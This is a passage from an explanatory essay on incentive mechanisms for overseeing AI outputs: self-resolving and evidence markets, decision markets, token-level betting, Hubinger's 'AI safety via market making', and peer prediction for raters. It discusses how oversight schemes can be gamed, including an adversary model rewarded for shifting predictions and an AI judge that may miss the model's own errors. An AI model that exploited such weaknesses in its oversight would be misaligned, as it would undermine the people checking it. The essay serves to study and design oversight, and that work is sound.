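Buterin recommends the scheme only for clear-cut cases such as scams. On subjective questions, he argues, a community should vote on what its members think, not on what they expect a moderator to think. The same caution applies to errors that experts overlook, because a trader who knows an answer is wrong, but also knows the auditor will miss it, makes money by betting that the answer will pass. Under Coyne's distinction between roles, these traders extend the auditor's judgment but cannot correct it.

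### Scoring early bets against the last one

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, do without an auditor. Their traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier reports and each state a probability once. After every report, the market stops with a small probability α. The last k traders receive a flat fee. Everyone else receives a payment under Hanson's rule, but with the final trader's probability in place of the truth. If the final report is f, a trader who moved the probability from r to r′ earns

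f × b ln(r′ / r) + (1 − f) × b ln((1 − r′) / (1 − r))

In the earlier example, where trader A moves from 50% to 80% and b is $100, A would gain $33 if the final report were 90% and lose about $8 if it were 60%.

The final trader has seen everybody's reports and so knows more than any earlier trader did. This is the defence of scoring traders against the final report, which might otherwise look like paying people to guess what others will say. If trader A honestly reports 80% and the others believe it, A's best forecast of a well-informed final report is also 80%. New evidence may push that report up or down, but A can't predict which.

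A might still exaggerate in the hope of swaying later traders, because among reports that agree, confident ones earn more than hesitant ones. This is the last remaining incentive to misreport, and the flat fee for the last k traders counters it by ensuring that at least k people report after anyone whose payment depends on the final probability. If those people have independent information, it outweighs A's influence.

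The paper gives a formula for a sufficient k. If every trader is like the rater in the earlier example, who becomes suspicious of 60% of faulty answers and 10% of sound ones, the formula gives k = 23, though fewer might be enough because the proof uses a cautious bound. To score about 20 traders in addition, Srinivasan and colleagues would set α at 1/43, so the average market would have 43 traders, each with a 42% chance of receiving the flat fee. If each trader spent two minutes reading the answer after seeing the previous report, the market would take almost an hour and a half. That may be fast enough for withdrawing an answer or training a model, but not for holding a reply back.

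The guarantee is that honest reporting is an equilibrium. It rests on five assumptions:

- Traders are rational and care only about their average payment, and everyone knows this.
- They start from the same prior.
- Different private signals lead to different beliefs, so that a trader's report reveals the signal behind it.
- The signals are independent once the truth is fixed.
- Every signal carries at least a minimum of information, and none is close to conclusive.

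Ordinary prediction markets need most of these assumptions too. Independence, for example, leads traders to reveal what they know immediately. If knowledge is split between two traders, as in the earlier pill example, either might gain by waiting for the other to bet.

The last assumption, which Srinivasan and colleagues add, fits oversight badly. It excludes both the lawyer who knows for certain that a court case is invented and the 99 people who have no idea. Suppose the lawyer raises the probability of an error from 10% to 99%, and the others, who can't tell that the lawyer is an expert, lower it to 15%. The final trader adopts their estimate, so the lawyer loses money despite being right. The independence assumption also fails if several traders have asked the same chatbot.

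There are other equilibria besides honest reporting. Everyone could repeat the opening probability, but they would earn nothing, because participants are paid only for changing it. Everyone could also swap the meanings of "wrong" and "not wrong", which Srinivasan and colleagues reasonably consider implausible.

They call experimental tests the most important next step. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2019 market on whether scientific studies would replicate. The organizers settled it on the final prices because the replications were taking too long, and those prices later turned out to be right 75% of the time. But the traders had expected the real results to decide their payments, so the market provides little evidence about how people bet when they know that only other people's opinions count. The same work calls an ordinary market that settles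 on its own price a bubble without any fundamental value. Random stopping and the buffer of k traders are meant to prevent a bubble, but so far only a proof supports them.

### Settling on submitted evidence

Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, ask traders for reasons as well as probabilities, and use the reasons to settle the bets. Their main example is the question of which AI model is better at some task. A piece of evidence is a test question with its correct answer, and it supports every model that gets the question right. Once traders have submitted K questions, the market closes. The organizer works out the share θ of questions that each model answered correctly, and draws the winner at random with probabilities that favour the better scores. With two models, A and B,

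P(A wins) = e^(θ_A/τ) / (e^(θ_A/τ) + e^(θ_B/τ))

where τ, called the temperature, controls how much luck is involved. If A gets 80 of 100 questions right and B gets 60, A wins with a probability of 88% when τ is 0.1.

Traders earn money for submitting evidence because b in Hanson's rule falls as good evidence accumulates. Suppose a trader submits questions that lower b from $100 to $95 and leaves the price at 50%. The trader receives 95 ln 0.5 − 100 ln 0.5, or about $3.47, whichever model wins. When the price is already 95%, the same contribution earns about a dollar on average, so evidence earns the most when the outcome is most uncertain. People who don't like gambling can take part by submitting evidence alone. The sponsor can still lose at most the starting value of b times ln n.

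Why is the lottery necessary? If the better score always won, someone with a bet on model B could profit by holding back the questions that B fails. With a lottery, each question makes only a limited difference. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader who holds m of the K questions can shift the winning probabilities by at most m/(Kτ) in total, summed over the models. By making τ large enough, the organizer can reduce the gain from withholding evidence below any chosen amount ε. Reporting honestly and submitting everything is then within ε of the best strategy, whatever the others do. (If an outside event settles the bets, it is strictly the best.)

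This protection makes the market's prices less informative. With τ at 0.1, a trader who holds five of the 100 questions might shift each model's chances by up to 25 percentage points. Raising τ to 1 limits the shift to 2.5 points, but then model A, with 80 correct answers to B's 60, wins only 55% of the time. A price that close to even odds is almost useless as an oversight signal. Hossain and colleagues reply that the organizer can ignore the lottery and look at the scores, which is fair. In that case, the test questions are the valuable product, and the betting is mainly a way to pay for them.

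Hossain and colleagues' proofs assume that traders already have their evidence and might hide it but won't fake it. In practice, someone has to reject questions that are irrelevant, wrong or repetitive. The researchers considered giving this job to other traders, but chose an AI model because traders may have bets of their own to protect. Anyone can challenge the model's decision by putting up money and writing a counterargument for it to evaluate. Challengers get their money back with a small reward if they succeed and lose it if they fail. The researchers accept that the AI judge remains a single point of failure, but expect it to make fewer mistakes as models improve. This is a serious weakness for oversight, because the judge may miss the same errors as the model under test, and it also decides the appeals.

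An evidence market seems best suited to comparing versions of a model already in use, where a developer has days to collect questions. It is less suited to judging a single answer, because the settlement rule counts pieces of evidence without weighing them. A court record showing that a cited case doesn't exist would count no more than one weak argument on the other side.

### How accurate the prices have been

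The best-known evidence for prediction markets comes from elections. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites a comparison of the Iowa Electronic Markets with 964 polls from five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The market price was closer to the result 74% of the time. However, polls are a fairly weak benchmark, because they measure how people would vote on the day they are asked, and it is easy to improve on them by correcting for their usual errors.

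*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares markets in the 2024 US election with statistical models that make such corrections. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On the presidential race, the three models scored between 0.241 and 0.252, about the same as always saying 50%, while the exchange PredictIt scored 0.219 and other markets did better still. But this is a single event, and a market that had overrated Donald Trump's chances for no good reason would also have scored well. In 24 district races, over six days, the model from the website FiveThirtyEight scored 0.192 and Kalshi scored 0.241. Kalshi was more accurate in only four of the 24.

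Experiments are more informative. The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency began in 2011. Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 of them to trade in a market or to state probabilities in a forecasting poll, and compared their accuracy on 261 geopolitical events. The market was more accurate than a simple average of the poll's forecasts. But it was less accurate than the combined forecasts of people who worked in teams, once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for its usual bias.

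The polls' biggest advantage came early in the life of long questions, and a live signal has to come early. The polls also didn't depend on large payments. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), the project's forecasters received $150 for taking part, regardless of accuracy, and the best 20 appeared on a public leaderboard. A developer that already knows its raters' track records may therefore gain little by making them trade. It would still need ground truth for some questions to keep those records.

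The closest precedent for betting on an expert audit is betting on whether published studies will replicate, meaning that a repeat of the study will find the same thing. Dreber and colleagues published results from the first such markets in 2015, and Camerer and colleagues later included markets in two large replication projects. *Predicting replicability* (2021) pools four such projects, covering 103 studies. Counting a final price above 50% as a prediction that a study would replicate, the markets were right about 75 studies (73%). Surveys of participants were right about 68 (66%). The surveys didn't beat the market in any of the projects, but a difference of seven studies is small.

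These results suggest what a developer could expect on difficult technical questions. The market misjudged more than a quarter of the studies, even though the participants were mostly researchers, the claims were in or near their own fields, and a real test decided who won. Its prices were further from 50% than the survey averages, which makes a market more useful for deciding whether to block an output, if the extra confidence is justified.

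### When few people trade

Prediction markets run inside companies are closer in size to what an AI developer could assemble. Hanson reports that small internal markets at Hewlett-Packard beat the official sales forecast six times out of eight. In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015) found that markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company had mean squared errors as much as 25% lower than those of the companies' expert forecasts. Google's traders were too optimistic about their own company, and a developer's staff might show the same bias when betting on its own model. The biases in the company markets shrank over time as traders gained experience and the less skilled ones left.

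A small market can work if its traders know the subject, but it can also fail badly. When Kalshi opened in 2021, its weekly markets on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations attracted an average of only $8,000 each, according to the magazine Asterisk (2026). A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one of them gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed a certain threshold, which they then did.

More money doesn't reliably solve the problem either. The author of the Asterisk article examined 6,797 potentially useful markets on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that higher trading volume went with greater accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. In shorter markets there was no statistically significant relationship. One explanation the article offers is that a few people making large bets account for much of the volume, so there is money without much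 of a crowd. Bets on a chatbot's answers would have to be very short. (The author built Google's current internal prediction market and now runs a company that sells AI forecasts, so has professional ties to both markets and their competitors.)

Kalshi and Polymarket now handle billions of dollars a month, much of it bet on sport. At Kalshi, sport accounted for 81% of trading in January by Alexander's count, and roughly 90% by Asterisk's. At Polymarket, Alexander put the share at 37%, and *Markets That Explain Themselves*, Gensyn's summary of its own evidence-market proposal, gives 39% for early 2026. Much of the rest goes on elections and cryptocurrency prices. Asterisk found a few dozen markets about AI, with $25 million in bets, mostly on which company would have the top-ranked model by a certain date. A developer that wanted people to bet on whether a particular answer was correct would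 have to pay them.

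## Betting on a model's next words

Traders in the previous section's markets judge an answer after the model has finished writing it. Betting could also start earlier and help decide what the model writes. A language model produces text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones, averaging about three-quarters of an English word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and software picks one, usually with some randomness.

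In token-level betting, people, or software agents betting for them, would trade on the leading candidates for each next token. Suppose a chatbot has written "The maximum daily dose is" and the leading candidates are "4" and "8". Each has a contract that pays $1 if the finished answer passes an expert's review. If "4" trades at 85 cents and "8" at 20 cents, the software writes "4", refunds the bets on "8" and opens new markets on the token after that. The signal would come early enough to stop an error before anyone read it.

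These contracts depend on the verdict on a model's answer. Bets on the words themselves are easy to manipulate. In "mention markets", people bet on whether a speaker will use a certain term, so the speaker can decide who wins. Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) describes how Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reciting a list of words from an $84,000 betting market. NPR's *Feds probe 'mention markets' amid White House Kalshi controversy* (August 2026) reported that US regulators were reviewing such markets and that Kalshi had withdrawn the ones about sport. A market on which token a model will write next would have the same weakness if a bettor could also edit the prompt. It would also be of little use, because the model already calculates a probability for each possible token.

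Token auctions look similar but have a different purpose. In *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models*, Paul Duetting and colleagues imagine advertisers who pay to influence a text as a model writes it. Each advertiser has its own language model, which represents what the advertiser would like the text to say. The advertiser's bid determines how much weight that model gets. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 and another $1, and their models give the token "flight" probabilities of 60% and 15%. An average weighted by bid gives "flight" a 45% chance of coming next. The bids show how much advertisers want a word to appear, and no one earns anything for judging correctly whether the text is true.

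Some developers ask raters to highlight the faulty words in a finished answer. This also produces judgments about individual words, but developers can only use them to correct the answer afterwards or help train the next model. The raters also don't compare each word with the alternatives the model could have written.

No one appears to have published a test of token-level betting with human bettors. The closest example is chess. *Using betting markets to make decisions* proposes opening a market on which move is most likely to win before each turn, then playing the favorite and refunding bets on the other moves. Users of Manifold, a play-money betting site, have tried something similar. Accrue's *Manifold Creator* lists markets from a game called "Manifold Plays Chess 3", including one on what the score would be after move 10 if White moved its queen to e2 on move 9. The listed markets on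 particular moves drew between 8 and 12 traders each, and White won. But chess is an easy case, because a computer can score any position in seconds and a game may take only 40 moves.

### When the prices choose the answer

A decision market is a set of markets whose prices determine what somebody does. Hanson proposed the idea in 1999. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives the example of a company's board that opens one market on the share price if it fires the chief executive and another on the price if it doesn't. The board then does whatever the traders think will lead to the higher price. It cancels the bets on the option it rejected, because nobody can find out how that option would have turned out.

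These canceled bets can make lying profitable. Suppose the market puts the chance that continuation A leads to a good answer at 80%, which is accurate, and the chance for continuation B at 50%. A trader correctly believes that B's chance is 70%. If the payments follow the logarithmic market scoring rule with b at $100, the last trader before the market closes faces this choice:

| Trader's strategy | Final prices | Continuation written | Expected profit |
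|---|---|---|---|
| Correct B | A 80%, B 70% | A | $0 |
| Correct B and push A down | A 60%, B 70% | B | $8.23 |

The honest trader improves the forecast for B but earns nothing, because the model writes A. The dishonest trader makes a false bet against A to get the model to write B, profits from correcting B's price and has the bet against A refunded. As a result, the user receives an answer with a 70% chance of being good instead of 80%. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar case, in which an expert persuades a company to choose solar power over wind. The expert's expected score rises from 0 to 2/9, while the company's chance of a profit falls from 2/5 to 1/3.

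The trick fails if someone else has time to push A's price back up for a profit. A token market would have to close almost immediately, so the fastest software would often make the last trade.

A worse problem for oversight is that the market can reward a trader more for letting an error through than for exposing it. Suppose A trades at 80% and B at 50%, and one trader has spotted an error that leaves A with only a 10% chance of passing review. If the trader honestly lowers A's price to 10%, the model writes B, and the trader gets a refund and no reward. If the trader lowers it only to 51%, the model writes A, and the trader's expected profit is about $76. A reader's comment on *Using betting markets to make decisions* makes the related point that, in chess, traders have little reason to search for the reply that ruins an attractive move, because finding it only gets everyone's money back.

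### Choosing at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, show how to restore honesty. The decision maker must choose at random, giving every option some chance, and must divide the payments for the chosen option by the probability of choosing it. If option a has probability d of being chosen, then

payment if a is chosen = (1/d) × ordinary payment

Bets on option *a* count only a fraction *d* of the time but pay 1/*d* times as much, so for every option, a trader earns on average what an ordinary prediction market would pay. Traders therefore no longer benefit from influencing the choice. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), they don't need to know the probabilities, as long as they trust that none is zero.

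Suppose the model writes the favorite 95% of the time and the other continuation 5%. The trader who honestly corrects B expects to make $8.23, even though the model will probably write A. Also pushing A down to 60% would cost $9.15 on average, turning the profit into a loss. The critic who knows about the error in A expects to make about $115 by lowering A's price to 10%, compared with $76 by stopping at 51%.

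However, the honest trader's $8.23 is now the average of a 95% chance of getting nothing, a 3.5% chance of winning $673 and a 1.5% chance of losing $1,022. The standard deviation is $177, compared with $39 in an ordinary market, so someone who dislikes risk would stay away.

The random choices also damage the text. At 5% per token, a 500-token answer would contain about 25 tokens that the market had rejected. For 95% of answers to contain none, the software could depart from the market's favorite only about once in 10,000 tokens. Payments on the rejected token would then have to be 10,000 times larger, and the trader who corrected B could lose about $510,000. Chen and colleagues prove that this tradeoff is unavoidable when only the chosen option's result can be observed. No payment rule makes honesty strictly best unless every option has some chance of being chosen, and as the smallest chance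 approaches zero, the sponsor's possible loss grows without limit.

They also doubt that decision makers would keep their word. A manager who has just learned which job candidate is better won't follow a dice roll that selects the other one. To keep its word, an AI developer would have to publish text that the traders had just identified as dangerous.

Unlike the manager, a developer can have the model finish the rejected continuation in private and send that version to the auditor as well. If the versions the auditor reads are drawn at random, regardless of the prices, traders gain nothing by changing which one the user sees, and the user can always get the version the market favors. The contract would have to specify how the model finishes each version, for instance by its usual method with no further betting. This approach gets around the impossibility result for anything an auditor can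 judge from the text alone. It doesn't help measure how an answer affects the user, because the user never sees the rejected version.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) has traders forecast an observable proxy for each option's consequences, so that their pay does not depend on which option is chosen. For a chatbot, the proxy might be another rater's opinion of each candidate response. The developer could then always choose the response that traders favor, but traders would also have a reason to predict the rater's mistakes.

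### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Decision markets are one case of a problem called performative prediction, in which a forecast affects the outcome it predicts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without the extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast above 70% triggers the care and so turns out to be far too high. A forecast of exactly 70% doesn't trigger it, and 90% of these patients then die, so the forecast looks fairly accurate. A system that only maximized its accuracy score would choose 70%, even though that forecast leads to the most deaths.

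The same thing could happen with a chatbot. If a high price for "this answer is wrong" makes the developer rewrite the answer, and the auditor approves the new version, the people who raised the alarm lose their bets. This gives them a reason to keep the price just below the level that triggers a rewrite. The developer can prevent this by sending the auditor the original answer, even if the user saw the rewritten one.

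Hudson's own remedy is to give each forecaster their accuracy score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the decision towards a more predictable option, because the rivals' scores rise by as much. Hudson proves that with at least two forecasters, the decision maker can always take the best option without randomizing. The decision maker can find it by repeatedly splitting the options in half and asking which half contains the better choice. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this would take about 17 comparisons.

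Hudson ran simulations with small neural networks, eight possible actions and eight outcomes, and found that ordinary training taught a model to steer the decision. The model became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all the actions. The decision maker's results stopped improving with ordinary training but kept improving with competitive scoring.

The proof assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. This is a reasonable approximation for two copies of the same model, but not for a human crowd, whose members know different things. Hudson lists relaxing the assumption as future work.

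### Tokens, sentences or whole answers

A 500-token answer is about 375 words, or 20 sentences. Suppose every choice has five candidates, ten traders bet on each candidate, and their time is worth $15 an hour. They get ten seconds to choose a token and 30 seconds to choose a sentence, which generously assumes that people can read and trade that fast. For whole answers, a separate group of ten traders spends two minutes on each of the five candidates.

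| What traders choose | Choices | Bets | Time | Labor cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 500 | 25,000 | 83 minutes | $208 |
| Sentences | 20 | 1,000 | 10 minutes | $25 |
| Whole answers | 1 | 50 | 2 minutes | $25 |

Whole answers are the fastest to judge because different people can read different answers at the same time, whereas nobody can judge an answer's second sentence until the market has settled on the first. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, a market on each token would have to close within 20 milliseconds to keep up. People can't react that fast, so they would have to bet through software they had written or trained beforehand. The software would then make the live judgments, and human judgment would enter only through the choice of which software to trust with money.

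Paying bettors enough is just as difficult. Most tokens barely change the chance that an answer is good, and the expected profit from a small correction is roughly proportional to the square of its size. With b at $100, someone who rightly moves a price from 80% to 81% expects to earn about three cents. Ten seconds of work at $15 an hour costs four cents, so b would have to be about $130 to cover the time. A market that opens at 80% could then cost the developer up to $212. Even if the developer canceled all bets on rejected tokens, the 500 markets on accepted tokens would all depend on the same verdict, so it would have to set aside about $106,000 for one answer, though the average cost would be far lower.

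A more sensible design would open markets only where the candidates lead to different meanings. Once a model has written "milli", for example, there is little to gain from betting on "grams". Ten markets at 30 seconds each would still take five minutes, which is too slow for a conversation.

The attraction of betting on tokens is that it could reveal where an answer went wrong. A single verdict on the whole answer says nothing about which of its 500 tokens was to blame. If v_t is the market's estimate, after token t, of the chance that the answer will pass, then the credit or blame for that token is

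c_t = v_t − v_(t−1)

The credits for all the tokens add up to the final verdict (1 or 0) minus the opening estimate. If the estimate is 80% before the model writes a dose of "8" grams and falls to 30% afterwards, that token gets 50 points of blame. Credit for each token would be useful for training, where developers often have only one score for a whole answer.

However, the method flags the token at which the traders noticed the problem, which may come later than the one that caused it. If they become suspicious only at the word "daily", the method flags "daily" instead of the wrong number before it. When an answer leaves out a vital warning, the estimate may not fall until the model ends the answer, so the method flags the invisible token that marks the end. Sentences seem a better unit, since a person can usually say what is wrong with one, and 20 estimates are enough to locate most errors.

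A second market can settle bets on individual steps faster. For chess, *Using betting markets to make decisions* suggests running one on who will win the game, closed to people who bet on the moves, and paying out bets on each move according to how that market reacts. People betting on moves wouldn't have to wait for the game to end or worry that a later blunder would spoil a good bet. But the second market has to react before the next move, and mistakes by its traders affect who gets paid.

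### Training a model to predict the verdict

Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, "AI safety via market making", keeps a price that responds to arguments but replaces the crowd of traders with two trained models. The market maker predicts what a human will conclude about a question after hearing the arguments. The adversary tries to find the argument that will change this prediction the most.

Suppose a human must judge whether a dose is safe. The market maker first predicts a 70% chance that the human will say yes. The adversary's first argument is that the dose exceeds the limit on the label, and the prediction drops to 20%. Its second is that the label was meant for children, and the prediction rises to 75%. When no further argument changes the prediction much, the human reads the whole exchange and gives a verdict. Training rewards the market maker for predictions close to that verdict and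 the adversary for the size of each change. After enough questions, the market maker should learn to start at 75%, because it can predict the arguments. The developer then discards the adversary and uses the market maker alone.

This would deal with the speed problem, because people give verdicts only during training and the finished model can answer immediately. But while the method pools arguments, it relies on one person's judgment. A developer could use a panel's majority verdict instead, though the market maker would then learn to predict the panel's shared errors.

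The adversary also has to be shortsighted, because if it planned ahead, it could release its evidence in small pieces and collect a reward for each one. Hubinger considers this requirement an advantage over rival schemes, because he expects that checking whether a model plans beyond the next step will be easier than checking how far ahead it plans.

Can the method answer questions that are too hard for the human? A critic argued that it would struggle even to add up a long list of numbers if the human could add only two at a time. Hubinger replied with a proof. The human agrees to accept only two kinds of argument:

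- The sum of a list with one number is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is x + y, because the market maker's own answers for the two halves are x and y.

For the list 3, 5, 2, 7, the adversary could cite the market maker's answers of 8 for the first half and 9 for the second, and the human could check that they add up to 17. If the market maker gave any other total, this argument would change its prediction and earn the adversary a reward. A market maker that the adversary can't exploit must therefore be right about single numbers, and if it is right about all lists up to a given length, it must also be right about lists one number longer. By induction, it is right about lists of any length. Hubinger argued that the same approach extends, in principle, to any problem a computer can solve.

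The critic objected that the human has to trust the market maker's answers about the halves, which may be wrong early in training. Mistakes could even support each other. The adversary might defend "2 + 5 = 8" by citing the market maker's belief that 8 − 5 = 2, and defend that belief by citing the first sum. Arithmetic avoids this circular reasoning because every list has shorter parts. The simpler parts of a question about medical ethics or foreign policy are much less clear. Hubinger thought the human could in theory insist on simpler parts, but the critic doubted that anyone could in practice.

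Another objection is that training may never settle on the truth. Once the market maker always predicts the final verdict correctly, the adversary earns no reward, so it would do better to keep its arguments unpredictable. Suppose the question is how many of a large number of coins landed heads, and the human counts each unseen coin as half a head. An adversary that reveals coins at random moves the estimate by half a head each time, so it keeps earning rewards. Hubinger answered that a properly shortsighted adversary wouldn't consider how its habits affect the market maker. The critic wasn't persuaded, because the random strategy earns more reward at every step.

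Some questions take far longer to settle than any training exercise lasts. Another commenter asked what would have happened if an educated person in 1690 had judged whether liberal democracy is a good idea. Hubinger said the answer depends on facts about neural networks that nobody yet knows. He also accepted that people might find some false arguments more convincing than any true ones, even after hearing every reply. In that case, the market maker would accurately predict a mistaken verdict.

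Tests have so far covered only parts of the proposal. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024), Holmes built a small version without the training and showed that existing models could play the two roles. In *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues ran a larger experiment, also without training, and with no human judges. They had two copies of the same model play market maker and adversary for up to ten rounds, stopping early if the last three predictions were within 20 percentage points of each other. They then compared the accuracy of the market maker's first and last answers.

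The experiment covered 16 models and five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The last answers from Alibaba's Qwen models were on average 6 to 10 points more accurate than the first, depending on the question set. The change ranged from -1 to about +3 points for OpenAI's models and from -1 to +5 points for Meta's Llama models. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set. OpenAI's two open-weight models each became less accurate on four of the five sets.

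Some of the gains may have come from the market maker having more time to think before its last answer than before its first. Gho and colleagues didn't report how much it would have improved by reconsidering without the market. They do report an advantage of up to 8% over debate, a method in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge. But their questions all had known answers, and they assumed that both models would argue in good faith, whereas Hubinger's adversary is rewarded for changing the prediction, whether or not its arguments are true.

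## Peer prediction: paying raters by comparison with other raters

Peer prediction pays each rater according to how their report relates to other raters' reports, so nobody has to find out whether an output was really faulty. Most of the betting schemes described so far depend on an auditor or judge to decide that. The raters also work separately, so a panel takes only as long as its slowest member, whereas traders in a market wait for one another.

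In the simplest version, output agreement, two raters judge the same output and each earns $1 if their reports match. The ESP Game, an online game in which pairs of players labeled images, rewarded players for matching labels. The rule makes sense for naming the animal in a photograph, because both players usually see the same thing.

Paying raters for agreeing with a peer works badly for rare faults. Suppose 90% of a model's outputs are fine, and raters judge both fine and faulty outputs correctly 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 outputs, a rater notices a fault in 80 of the 100 faulty ones and mistakenly sees one in 180 of the 900 fine ones. When a rater sees a fault, the chance that it is real is therefore 80/260, or 31%. The chance that a peer also reports a fault is 0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2, or about 38%. If agreement pays $1, reporting the fault earns 38 cents on average, while saying "fine"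 earns 62 cents.

With raters this accurate, output agreement rewards an honest report of a fault only if more than 20% of outputs are faulty. Even then, if all raters say "fine" every time without reading anything, each earns the full $1 per output, compared with 68 cents if they all report honestly.

### Scoring the prediction behind a report

In *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a remedy for online reviews, which they called the peer-prediction method. A buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated eBay seller still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so would hide the bad experience if the site paid reviewers for agreeing with each other.

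Under their method, the rater still reports only "fault" or "fine". The developer works out what an honest report implies about a peer's report, and pays the rater for the accuracy of that prediction under a proper scoring rule. In the example, a report of a fault implies a 38.5% chance that the peer will report one too, and a report of "fine" implies a 21.6% chance. With the logarithmic rule and a fixed fee of $2, a rater who has seen a fault faces these payments:

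| Report | Paid if the peer reports a fault | Paid if the peer says "fine" | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | $1.04 | $1.51 | $1.33 |
| Fine | $0.47 | $1.76 | $1.26 |

A rater who reports a fault earns more when the peer disagrees, because even an honest report of a fault implies that the peer will probably say "fine". A rater who sees a fault would still earn less on average by reporting "fine", because that report implies too high a probability that the peer will say "fine". A rater who sees nothing wrong also does best by reporting honestly, by a margin of about 6.5 cents. Honest reporting is therefore an equilibrium, and raters don't have to calculate anything if they trust the developer to do it correctly.

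The developer, however, has to know how common faults are and how often raters flag faulty and sound outputs, and the raters have to share these beliefs. In this example, honesty would still pay best if the developer thought that 20% of outputs were faulty when the true figure was 10%. But if it thought the figure was 30%, a rater who saw a fault and knew the true rate would earn about 4 cents more by saying "fine". Miller and colleagues discuss estimating these probabilities from past ratings, but the estimates may be out of date as soon as the developer changes the model, which is when oversight matters most.

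Always saying "fine" is also an equilibrium. If everyone does it, each rater earns $1.76 per output, compared with an average of $1.44 when everyone is honest, and nobody gains by being the first to change. This equilibrium is called uninformative because the reports don't depend on what the raters noticed. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, cite a proof by Jurca and Faltings that if two raters give only a yes/no report on one item, and honesty is an equilibrium, then some uninformative equilibrium pays more. According to *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020), a later version of the method makes honesty pay better than any other equilibrium, but the developer still needs to know the full prior.

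*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to manage without that knowledge. A developer can ask raters to predict each other's answers, as the Bayesian truth serum does, or have each rater judge several similar items.

### Subtracting agreement on different items

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, showed how to use several items. In its simplest form, their rule pays a rater

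1 if the report matches a peer's report on the same output
− 1 if it also matches that peer's report on a different output

A match between reports on different outputs can only reflect the raters' habits, such as usually saying "fine". Subtracting it leaves the agreement that comes from looking at the same thing. In the example, each rater reports a fault on 26% of outputs, so the expected payments are:

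| Rater saw | Report | Match on same output | Match on different output | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fault | Fault | 38.5% | 26% | +12.5 cents |
| A fault | Fine | 61.5% | 74% | −12.5 cents |
| No fault | Fine | 78.4% | 74% | +4.4 cents |
| No fault | Fault | 21.6% | 26% | −4.4 cents |

The honest minority report now earns more than the honest majority report. A rater who always says "fine" without reading, or who tosses a coin, earns nothing on average, whether or not the other raters are honest, because such reports match another rater's equally often on the same output and on a different one.

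Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more. Raters could earn the same by all swapping the meanings of "fault" and "fine", but they would have to coordinate and would gain nothing from it. If each output also has some chance, however small, of going to a trusted rater who is honest and right more than half the time, careful, honest reporting becomes essentially the only equilibrium. This holds even if the developer doesn't know who the trusted raters are.

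Oversight often needs more than a yes/no verdict, and the simple rule can fail when raters have three or more options. Suppose they grade outputs as fine, slightly harmful or seriously harmful. This invented table gives how much more often two raters choose each pair of grades for the same output than for different outputs, in percentage points:

| | Fine | Slight | Serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | +14.0 | −5.2 | −8.8 |
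| Slight | −5.2 | +3.2 | +2.0 |
| Serious | −8.8 | +2.0 | +6.8 |

If raters are paid only for exact matches, honest raters earn 14.0 + 3.2 + 6.8 = 24 cents per output. When one rater answers "slight", the other is more likely than usual to answer "serious", so if both report every slight harm as serious, they also collect the two +2.0 entries and earn 28 cents.

Shnayder and colleagues solve this with a method called correlated agreement. It counts two grades as matching whenever their entry in the table is positive. In symbols, the entry for grades i and j is

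Δ_ij = P(i and j on the same output) − P(i) × P(j)

and a pair of reports scores 1 if Δ_ij is above zero and 0 otherwise. As before, the developer subtracts the score for reports on different outputs. Honest raters then collect every positive entry and no negative ones. No other strategy can earn more, and ignoring the outputs still earns exactly zero, because each row of the table adds up to zero.

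The developer needs only the signs in the table, which it can often guess or else estimate from the reports. To stop raters from influencing their own scoring, Shnayder and colleagues split the outputs in half and use the signs from each half to score the other. Their bound on the number of outputs needed grows with the cube of the number of grades, so five grades may take about 16 times as many outputs as two.

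The method can't always distinguish between two answers. In the invented table, "slight" and "serious" have the same pattern of signs, so raters earn the same whichever of the two they report. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that, in general, honesty is strictly best if no two rows and no two columns of signs are identical. Shnayder and colleagues checked how often such problems arise in 325,523 peer grades from online courses, covering 104 questions. The simple exact-match rule was safe for about a third of the questions with three options and for none of those with more. Correlated agreement could distinguish all the grades on roughly half of the questions.

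### Paying for comparisons between answers

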